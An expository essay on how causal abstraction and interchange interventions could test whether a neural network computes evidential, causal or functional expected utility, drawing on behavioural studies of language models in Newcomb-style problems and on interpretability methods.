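# Causal abstraction as a test of whether a neural network implements a decision theory

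## Three ways to compute expected utility, and why choices alone do not show which one a network uses

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between acts whose outcomes are uncertain. Under the main rival theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Causal abstraction, a method from the study of how neural networks work, tests whether a network runs a given algorithm by checking whether changes to the network's internal states have the same effects as matching changes in the algorithm. It could show whether a network that makes choices computes expected utility, and by which rule.

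### Newcomb's problem and the three rules

The rules lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already examined the person and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor is usually right, and nobody can change the contents now.

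*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) treats two arguments as central. The first is that people who take one box will probably get $1 million and people who take both will probably get only $1,000, so it is better to take one. The second is that the opaque box is already full or empty, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so it is better to take both.

Each argument corresponds to a way of filling in one general formula:

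EU(a) = Σₛ w(s, a) · U(a, s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a possible state of the world (box full or box empty), and U(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. The dependence weight w(s, a) is the probability a rule assigns to *s* when evaluating *a*. The three rules differ only in this weight.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act:

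EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

This is conditional expected utility. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) needs the notion of a causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from the values of its causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, illustrates the idea with the smoking lesion, a standard case in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. Background factors determine the lesion; the lesion and other factors determine smoking; lesion, smoking and chance determine cancer. An intervention on smoking deletes the equation for smoking and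 puts a fixed value in its place. Learning that someone smokes raises the probability that they have the lesion. Making them smoke does not, because the lesion lies upstream of the deleted equation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention that sets the act to *a* is do(a), and CDT takes its weights from there:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · U(a, s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by interventional expected utility. In Newcomb's problem the choice does not affect the forecast, so the probability that the opaque box is full is the same number *p* whichever act the agent considers. Taking only that box has an expected payoff of $1,000,000*p*, and taking both has $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. An agent that follows CDT therefore takes both for every value of *p*.

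Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure that may also run, or leave its mark, somewhere else, for example in the predictor's forecast. It asks how things would stand if that procedure returned *a*:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | the procedure returns a) · U(a, s)

This is logical-counterfactual expected utility. The bar in the formula marks a supposition rather than ordinary conditioning, and its exact meaning is still disputed, though its effect in familiar cases is clearer. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test of language models from early 2026, describes FDT as counting only correlations that "run through your decision algorithm". In Newcomb's problem, the forecast tracks the decision procedure, so FDT takes one box, with the same arithmetic as EDT. In the smoking lesion problem,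 as it is usually told, the lesion does not act through the procedure, so FDT smokes, as CDT does.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A second case is closer to the situation of AI systems, which can meet exact copies of themselves. Two copies of one agent each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy cares only about its own points.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
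|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 2 | 0 |

A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability *r* to the twin cooperating. Cooperation is then worth *r* − (1 − *r*) = 2*r* − 1 and defection is worth 2*r*, so the reasoner defects because defection is worth one point more for any *r*. An evidential reasoner who is sure that the twin will do the same compares 1 for cooperating with 0 for defecting, and cooperates. A functional reasoner makes the same comparison, but does so because one procedure produces both acts, so supposing that the procedure outputs cooperation means supposing that the twin cooperates too.

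An agent's choice does not by itself show which rule it uses, because the choice also depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the copies choose at random with a shared probability of cooperating, and the agent considers every value of that probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its own cooperation is then moderate evidence that the shared probability is high. The chance that the twin cooperates is 2/3 if the agent cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. Conditional expected utility is 1/3 for cooperating and 2/3 for defecting, so the evidential reasoner defects, as the causal one does.

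CDT can also recommend taking one box. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and that the chooser could not then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. If they might be the simulation, their choice might cause the box to be filled.

### What tests of behaviour have found

Most of what we know about language models and decision theory comes from asking the models questions. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* put Newcomb's problem to seven models, and all seven took one box. When the test cut the $1 million prize to $1,001, two of them, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both. At 99% accuracy, the figure DeepSeek assumed, conditional expected utility is about $991 for one box and $1,010 for two, so an agent that follows EDT exactly should switch. The post instead reads switching as a sign that a model was not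 reasoning from principle. Grok worked out roughly the same two figures but still took one box, so on this evidence it departed from the formula that DeepSeek followed.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the correlation by telling nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 had its highest cooperation rate, 70%, at 80% similarity and never cooperated at 100%.

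The six rising curves look like what conditional expected utility would produce, and in their written reasoning some models did treat the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. But the score at which a model should start cooperating also depends on what it assumes a non-matching opponent will do. With the payoffs in the table above, the threshold is 50% if that opponent is assumed to defect and 75% if it is assumed to do the opposite of whatever the model does. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the transcripts, the first far more often. They also found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. Such scores give no evidence about the opponent's choice, so at least part of the cooperation may be a reaction to the word "similarity".

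The most systematic test is DTBench, a set of handwritten multiple-choice questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI, it now contains 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, such as what EDT would recommend in a given story, and 130 attitude questions, such as whether the model itself would take one box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly.

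Capability on DTBench correlates with rejecting the CDT answer at 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and 0.8 across all models. For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts rejection equally well, also at 0.97, so anything else that changed between generations, including the training text, could explain the trend.

A move away from CDT also doesn't necessarily mean a move towards EDT. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model, members of the DTBench team explained that EDT and FDT almost always agree on the benchmark, so the trend fits either theory about equally well. They had included few problems like the smoking lesion because defenders of EDT deny that EDT recommends abstaining in realistic versions. The team also pointed to "confounded" questions, such as one that asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training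 method will produce an agent that leans towards CDT. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but a model could give it for reasons unrelated to its own view of CDT.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 examines the models' reasoning as well as their choices. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of these it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. This is the best behavioural evidence so far for FDT over EDT, though it rests on 12 cases and on the model's own account of what FDT implies. In one transcript the model also recognised the problem, named the paper it came from and noted which answer the paper defends. A model that remembers the literature can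 choose FDT's answer without computing anything like FDT's formula.

### Training a model towards causal decision theory

In August 2026, researchers showed that training can move these attitudes by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. Each of their 32 prompts described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt, without using words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory". At every training step, the model wrote 16 responses to a prompt. Each response's score was the average number of points its choice would win against the other 15. Training made responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

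Such a scheme favours defection even when nearly everyone cooperates. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points, a defector earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the group averages 0.9. The scoring holds the other responses fixed when comparing choices, as a causal reasoner does.

After 70 training steps, the researchers asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only three of the 24 concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, while seven involved a predictor and eight involved several parties, so the change had spread well beyond the training task.

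It is much less clear what changed inside the model. Training may have replaced one dependence weight with another, or it may have made Kimi more likely to use the argument that defection wins whatever the twin does, or to favour the theory it associates with defecting. One follow-up suggests that the new view was not very firm. Before training, Kimi never answered "yes" when asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational; afterwards it did so 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model never answered "yes" in 20 attempts, and its reasoning tended to end in agreement with the forum.

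A network's written reasoning doesn't show which calculation it uses either. In a sample from the first training step, Kimi works through the argument for defecting, then the argument that its twin will mirror it, and goes back and forth several times before cooperating. The text contains both calculations, but we can't tell from it which one produced the choice, or whether either did.

### From answers to internal states

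That leaves the network's computation to examine. A neural network produces its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers between input and output are called hidden activations. The network is therefore itself a causal model, in which the activations are the variables and the learned weights determine the equations.

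An experimenter can intervene on this model by overwriting an activation partway through a run, for instance with its value from a run on another input, and letting the later layers run on the changed activation. The do(a) in CDT's formula, by contrast, is an intervention that the agent simulates within its own model of the world.

Two networks could both cooperate with their twins but compute the choice differently. One estimates how likely the twin is to cooperate given each act, multiplies by the payoffs and picks the act with the larger total. The other has learned to cooperate when a prompt mentions an identical copy. If an experimenter finds the first network's activation for "the twin cooperates if I do" and lowers it from 1 to 0.4, the value of cooperating should drop from 1 to −0.2, below the 0 for defecting, and the choice should flip. The second network has no such quantity to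 lower, but the two could give the same answer to every question on DTBench. What would an experimenter have to find inside a network, and what would have to happen when they changed it, to show that the network computes one of the three formulas rather than just giving the same answers?

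## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm by comparing the two as causal models. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the comparison with a network that adds three numbers. The network always outputs the correct sum, but it could compute that sum in several ways. One candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers, stores the third, and then adds it to the partial sum.

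### Swapping a partial sum

The Stanford AI Lab works through the example with the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 4, 5, 6. On 1, 3, 5, the algorithm computes a partial sum of 4 and returns 9. On 4, 5, 6, it computes a partial sum of 9 and returns 15. If the algorithm runs on 1, 3, 5 again, but with the partial sum of 4 replaced by the 9 from the other run, it adds the third number, 5, and returns 14.

Suppose an experimenter suspects that a group of neurons holds the partial sum. They record those neurons' activations while the network runs on 4, 5, 6. Then they run the network on 1, 3, 5 and overwrite the same neurons with the recorded activations. If the neurons play the role of the partial sum, the network must also return 14. This is called an interchange intervention. The input being run (1, 3, 5) is the base input, and the input that supplies the activations (4, 5, 6) is the source input.

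Other outputs would suggest that the neurons play other roles. If these neurons don't affect the output, it stays at 9. If they carry only the third number, it becomes 10, and if they carry the sum of all three, it becomes 15. A single swap can also be ambiguous. An output of 12 would fit both neurons that carry the first number alone (4 + 3 + 5) and neurons that carry the sum of the last two (1 + 5 + 6). Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to give the same output after the swap for every choice of base and source. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs. The experimenter then repeats the test on the neurons that supposedly hold the third number.

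### The formal condition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states the general condition for a network N to implement an algorithm A. The alignment map, τ, takes a complete state of the network (the value of every activation) and returns a complete state of the algorithm. Many network states can correspond to one algorithm state, just as many patterns of voltage in a computer can correspond to the same number.

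A second map, ω, matches interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. Overwriting the whole group of neurons with its activations on the input 4, 5, 6 corresponds to setting the partial sum to 9. Overwriting half of the group may not correspond to any intervention on the algorithm. Two interventions match only if the network states that remain possible after the first translate into exactly the algorithm states that remain possible after the second. A network intervention that corresponds to setting the partial sum to 9 must therefore fix the partial sum at 9 and leave the algorithm's other variables free.

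The condition is that for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

Here Run(N, i) is the complete state that the network reaches after intervention *i*. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network and translates the result, while on the right they translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. The two results must be equal. In the example, both must be a partial sum of 9, a stored third number of 5 and an output of 14. A swap that changed the stored third number would violate the condition even if the output were correct.

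*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and outputs whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results.

In the network, one pair of neurons computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which add up to the distance *p* between the first two inputs. Another pair of neurons does the same for the last two inputs, giving *q*. The later layers compute

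max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

This is 0 when the answer is yes and 0.01 when it is no. Under the alignment map, the first pair of inputs counts as matching when the first two neurons have equal values.

On the base input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match and the answer is yes. On the source input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first two neurons hold 1 and 0. Inserting those values into the base run sets *p* to 1 and leaves *q* at 0, so the output rises to 0.01 and the answer becomes no. Changing "the first pair matches" from true to false in the algorithm also changes the answer to no. For a larger network that compares shapes, Geiger and colleagues used code to check all 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and all 531,441 for swapping both at once from different sources.

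### How much freedom the map has

The equation on its own defines an exact transformation, a notion Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. An exact transformation requires interventions to have matching effects in the two models, but doesn't require each variable of the algorithm to have its own part of the network.

Constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019, adds that requirement. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of neurons, no two groups overlap, and the map ignores any neurons left over. The handmade network above meets this standard.

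Trained networks are usually less tidy, because one neuron often helps to encode several things. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers could not find the same algorithm in groups of neurons in a network trained on the equality task, but did find it after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Distributed abstraction allows for this by letting the experimenter re-code each layer in any reversible way and then divide the re-coded values, instead of the neurons, into groups.

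A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows why re-coding matters. A model returns 1 only if two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It stores them in two neurons, rotated by 20 degrees:

n₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

n₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The next step undoes the rotation and returns 1 if the recovered inputs add up to exactly 2. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the neurons hold 0.34 and 0.94. When both inputs are 1, they hold 1.28 and 0.60. An experimenter who wants to change x₁ from 0 to 1 might copy the first neuron's value from the second run into the first run. But each neuron mixes both inputs, so the recovered values now add up to 2.20 and the model still returns 0. If the experimenter undoes the rotation, swaps x₁ and rotates back, the model returns 1, as it should. In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so experimenters usually have to learn it from data.

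Most experimenters also test a different range of values from the one the versions above cover. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the usual practice "input-restricted". The experimenter inserts only values that the network produces on real inputs, or that arise from earlier swaps of the same kind. This is convenient because the experimenter can copy the pattern of activations that means "9" from a run where the partial sum is 9, without knowing what that pattern is.

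Under this restriction, an experimenter can lower a network's estimate of the chance that its twin cooperates from 1 to 0.4 only by using a source prompt on which the relevant activation represents 0.4. If no prompt produces that value, the test cannot show what the network would do with it.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score for a match is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two agree. Swaps between different inputs can detect mismatches that ordinary testing misses. IIA can also measure partial matches.

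The Stanford AI Lab notes that networks can have perfect accuracy on a task without having perfect IIA. The network that simply cooperates with identical copies could be an example, since it has no conditional probabilities to swap.

Even an IIA of 100% does not establish the full condition, because IIA compares only outputs. Erik and co-authors make this point in an Alignment Forum post comparing several such tests. A candidate algorithm can include steps that the network lacks and still score perfectly, as long as those steps never affect the output. The 2021 paper on the addition network proved that a perfect score is enough, but only for an algorithm with a single intermediate variable.

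Tests that swap one variable at a time can also miss differences between algorithms. Suppose a network makes five copies of the same yes-or-no result and takes a majority vote. Changing any one copy never changes the output. Erik and co-authors construct a different algorithm whose five parts do different jobs, but in which no single change affects the output. This algorithm passes every test that swaps one variable, but fails when the experimenter swaps several together. Any formula for expected utility has several parts, including probabilities, payoffs and a total for each act, so testing whether a network implements such a formula also requires joint swaps.

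### Why finding the information is not enough

A more common way to study a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from the network's activations. If a probe can recover the partial sum from a group of neurons, those neurons contain that information, but the rest of the network may never use it. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. An interchange intervention on such information would leave the output unchanged, showing that the network does not rely on it.

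This difference matters especially for language models that have read about decision theory. Claude Fable 5, for example, can work out what EDT and CDT each recommend, so a probe might find both answers in its activations even if only one of them, or neither, determines its own choice.

Experimenters can also delete information from a network and see whether performance suffers. This tests whether the network uses the information, but Geiger and colleagues point out that it does not show how. If a network stopped cooperating after losing all information about the twin's likely behaviour, we would learn that its choice depends on that information, but not whether it multiplies a probability by a payoff or follows a simple rule about copies.

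Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests a specific algorithm, but does so by making changes that should make no difference. If the addition network uses a partial sum, then on the input 1, 3, 5 an experimenter should be able to replace the activations that encode that sum with those from 2, 2, 8 and still get 9, because both inputs have a partial sum of 4. Activations that play no part in the algorithm can come from any input. The full procedure works backwards from the output, replacing activations throughout the network in this way, and its score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

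Neither test is stricter in every case. Causal scrubbing can mix activations from more inputs at once than ordinary interchange interventions can, so it may catch errors that they miss. But Erik and co-authors describe an empty hypothesis that causal scrubbing always accepts, in which every step of the algorithm stores everything it receives. All the information then matters, so causal scrubbing can't replace any of it and the output never changes.

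Interchange interventions test rival decision theories more directly than causal scrubbing does. Causal scrubbing would replace the network's estimate of its twin's behaviour with an equal estimate from another prompt and check that the network still cooperates. An interchange intervention would insert a different estimate and check whether the choice changes as a particular formula requires.

### When an abstraction explains behaviour

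Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to address the older philosophical question of what makes it true that a physical system, such as a brain or a computer, carries out a particular computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the states of the computation and follow one another in the same order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that, with a suitable choice of mapping, almost any object would then carry out almost any computation.

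Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a stricter requirement, "No Computation without Abstraction". A system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after a reversible re-coding. The mapping between the two must preserve the effects of interventions as well as the order of states.

They also adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. An interchange intervention can deliberately cause such an error. If an experimenter inserts an estimate of 0.4 while the prompt describes the twin as an exact copy, the inserted activation misrepresents the twin, and the network should make the choice that fits the false estimate.

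The triviality objection still applies, however. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the re-coding can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every possible output can be reached from some state of each layer.
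- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The second condition is important because a complicated enough re-coding can act like a lookup table. If a hidden state identifies the input, the re-coding can assign that state the values the algorithm's variables have on that input. It can also be chosen so that each swap produces a hidden state that leads to the required output, in which case the re-coding, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

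This would make the test useless for telling EDT from FDT on Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, where a network that makes the choices they agree on could count as implementing both. The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and reached 100% IIA on untrained language models with random weights, even though the models could not do the task.

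Geiger, Harding and Icard give a simpler example of a doubtful match. A circuit solves the equality task in one step, by looking up the answer from all four inputs. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record to produce the answer. With the right re-coding, the circuit still counts as implementing the algorithm that checks each pair separately. But to "set the first pair to matching", the experimenter must then change the stored value and also replace the rule that produces the answer with one that depends only on the second pair.

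Their reply to the objection depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is only to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs, they are inclined to accept even strange matches as genuine, because the mapping still shows how to control the system through the algorithm's variables. They concede the interventions may be too complicated for anyone to carry out.

More often, though, researchers want to predict what a system will do in cases they have not tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the match must then rely on encodings the system itself uses when it handles new inputs. Suppose a child learns to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to represent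 "same" may have represented only "same facial expression".

Some evidence suggests that simple mappings can support such predictions in language models. Huang and colleagues, cited by Geiger, Harding and Icard, located variables inside models using only linear re-codings, such as rotations. Those variables helped predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task, for example when a question about whether a price falls within a range switched from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

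A claim that a network computes conditional expected utility should pass the same kind of test. If an experimenter finds how the network encodes the probability that the opaque box is full given that the agent takes one box, the same encoding should work when the prize changes from money to medicine. If the claim is about decisions in general, the same kind of encoding should also represent the probability that a twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates.

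## Writing conditional and interventional expected utility as algorithms that can be tested

An experimenter who wants to test a network for EDT or CDT first has to write each rule as a causal model, with a variable for every quantity that a swap might change. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat both rules as procedures that someone could program into a machine. The agent starts with a model of the world. For each act, it alters a copy of the model to represent how things would be if it performed that act, and uses the copy to calculate the act's expected utility. It then performs the act with the highest expected utility. The theories differ only in what the model contains and how the agent alters it. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, also uses the same calculation for EDT, CDT and an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's,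 but changes the causal network differently for each theory before the calculation begins.

### The steps the rules share

With two acts and two possible states, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a dependence weight w(s, a) for each pair of act and state.
2. Multiply each weight by the utility U(a, s).
3. Add up the products for each act.
4. Compare the two totals and output the act with the larger one.

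Each algorithm has four weights, four products, two totals and one choice. EDT and CDT differ only in step 1, so only a test of that step can distinguish them. If an experimenter finds the total for one act, raises it and sees the choice flip, that is some evidence that the network compares values, but it fits both rules equally well.

Suppose the act and the state have a common cause, *c*. Both rules then compute the weight as an average over the values of *c*:

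w(s, a) = Σ_c v(c, a) · P(s | a, c)

For EDT, v(c, a) is P(c | a), the probability of the common cause given the act. For CDT, it is simply P(c).

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, derive this difference from Bayes' rule, which gives

P(c | a) = P(a | c) · P(c) / Σ_c′ P(a | c′) · P(c′)

If an outside intervention sets the act, the act no longer depends on *c*. P(a | c) is then the same for every value of *c*, so it cancels and leaves P(c). In a more detailed version of the two algorithms, the probability of the act under each value of the common cause is therefore an input that EDT uses and CDT ignores.

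Ortega and colleagues give an example with two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. Suppose it picks box 1 at random. If it conditions on its own pick as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. If it treats the pick as an intervention, it still assigns that a probability of 1/2. Ortega and colleagues also show that supervised training can teach a system to do either, depending on whether the error signals are factual or counterfactual, so an experimenter has no reason to rule out either algorithm in advance.

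### The smoking lesion in numbers

Suppose half the population has the lesion, including 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. The chance of cancer is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, whether or not the person smokes. Smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10.

EDT weights the lesion by 0.8 when it evaluates smoking and by 0.2 when it evaluates refraining. The chance of cancer is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for smoking and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for refraining. CDT weights the lesion by 0.5 for both actions, so the chance of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 either way.

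| | EDT: smoke | EDT: refrain | CDT: smoke | CDT: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight on the lesion** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of cancer** | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Expected utility** | −6.4 | −2.6 | −4 | −5 |

EDT recommends refraining, and CDT recommends smoking. Altair works through a similar case, in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and sometimes ill, and finds that EDT recommends the pleasant act only if the pleasure divided by the harm exceeds the difference between the chance of harm given the act and the chance given abstaining. In the smoking case, that ratio is 1/10, well below 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. EDT would recommend smoking only if its value were more than 4.8, whereas CDT recommends it for any positive value.

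The table also shows what should happen after a swap. If an experimenter lowers EDT's weight on the lesion given smoking from 0.8 to 0.3, the chance of cancer given smoking falls to 0.34 and the value of smoking rises to −2.4. That is higher than −2.6, the value of not smoking, so the choice flips. CDT has no such variable, but it does have P(lesion). Lowering P(lesion) from 0.5 to 0.3 changes the value of smoking to −2.4 and the value of not smoking to −3.4, so smoking still wins by exactly 1. No value of P(lesion) changes CDT's choice in this problem. A network that used no probabilities and only checked whether smoking is better both with and without the lesion would make the same choice. To find CDT's weights by watching choices, the experimenter needs problems in which the better act depends on the state.

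EDT may also need a variable for how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, EDT's P(s | a) is defined as P(s and a) divided by P(a), while CDT's causal probabilities don't require P(a). Philosophers disagree about whether a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its own acts. Isaac Levi held that deliberation leaves no room for predicting one's own choice, and James Joyce replied that an agent may sensibly predict it.

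A problem from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how much these self-predictions can matter. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a check-up. Suppose she is sure that only a ray could make her take the $100. Given that she takes it, she expects to end up $900 worse off, so under EDT she takes the $1. If she is sure that only a ray could make her take the $1, taking it is worth −$999, so under EDT she takes the $100. Under CDT she takes the $100 in both cases. An experimenter who found a network's prediction of its own choice could replace it with the opposite prediction and see whether the choice changed to match.

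### How the act and the state are related

CDT can't compute its weights from correlations alone. Ortega and colleagues point out that if someone placed the prize in response to the choice, intervening on the choice would give the same answer as conditioning on it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the difference using Pearl's three levels of causal model. EDT needs only the first level, associations, while CDT also needs the second, the effects of interventions.

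The CDT algorithm therefore needs another variable to represent how the act and the state are related. In the table below, "yes" means that a theory lets the correlation between act and state affect the weights.

| Relation | Example | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The act causes the state** | Smoking causes cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **They share a common cause** | A lesion causes both | Yes | No | No |
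| **A predictor runs the same computation** | Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the experimenter changes this variable from "common cause" to "the act causes the state" but leaves the correlation as it was, with a 74% chance of cancer for smokers and 26% for others. EDT's calculation stays the same. CDT's calculation now includes the whole correlation, so its values become −6.4 for smoking and −2.6 for refraining, and its choice changes from smoking to refraining. This is a more direct test of CDT than swapping P(lesion), because it changes the output.

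The last row separates CDT from FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares show that followers of EDT and CDT can use the same model for Newcomb's problem as for the smoking lesion, with a disposition to take two boxes replacing the lesion and an empty box replacing death from cancer. A follower of FDT needs two different models, because the prediction depends on her decision procedure and the lesion does not. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the general rule that FDT behaves just like CDT whenever the agent's act is the only thing that depends on its decision function. To represent anything else that depends on that function, FDT needs variables that CDT does not have.

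One variable for the relation between the act and the state is enough only when their correlation has a single source. In Sjölander's version of the smoking lesion, smoking may also cause some cancer. If it adds 0.05 to everyone's risk, the chance of cancer under CDT is 0.55 for smoking and 0.5 for refraining, and the expected utilities are −4.5 and −5. These figures include the 0.05 that smoking causes but not the rest of the difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers. A network that handles such cases needs a separate variable for each causal link, or at least for each path between the act and the state.

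### The experimenter's intervention and the agent's

The do(a) in CDT's formula is an intervention that the agent simulates in its own model of the world. This step gives the CDT algorithm P(c) instead of P(c | a). Carl, the imaginary CDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares, performs it once for each act he considers, whether or not anyone is experimenting on him.

This step is different from the experimenter's own intervention on the network, though the two are easy to confuse. An experimenter might overwrite the activations that encode the network's final choice, so that it outputs "smoke", and think of this as do(smoke). Forcing the choice would have the same result in a network that follows EDT, one that follows CDT and one that chooses at random, because the choice is the last variable in the algorithm.

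A network doesn't have to reason causally to respond to interventions. For example, lowering P(lesion | smoke) from 0.8 to 0.3 is a causal intervention on an evidential calculation.

The simulated intervention may also be hard to see. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which may contain very little. A network that follows CDT could just pass on the number 0.5, without building a picture of a world in which the lesion has stopped influencing smoking. The experimenter would recognise this step because the weights would change with the share of people who have the lesion, but not with how strongly smoking indicates it.

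Sjölander uses separate variables for the agent's model and the world. The variable M contains the agent's model, which may be wrong, and D records which decision theory the agent follows. Together, M and D determine the act of an agent that follows EDT or CDT. Intervening on M changes the agent's estimates, and intervening on D changes the rule it applies to them.

A language model that can answer questions about both theories might have something like D inside it. If so, the experimenter could run a prompt that asks what EDT recommends in the smoking case, insert the relevant activations from a prompt that asks about CDT, and see the answer change from "refrain" to "smoke". They would have to check separately whether the same activations affect the model's own choices.

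### Lewis's and Skyrms's versions of causal decision theory

The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms each wrote CDT without a simulated intervention. They put the causal information into the states instead. Lewis's states are dependency hypotheses, each of which says in full how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on its present acts. If K stands for such a hypothesis, the rule is

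EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) · U(K, a)

Skyrms's K is a full list of the factors the agent can't influence. He writes U(K, a) as a further average over the factors the agent can influence.

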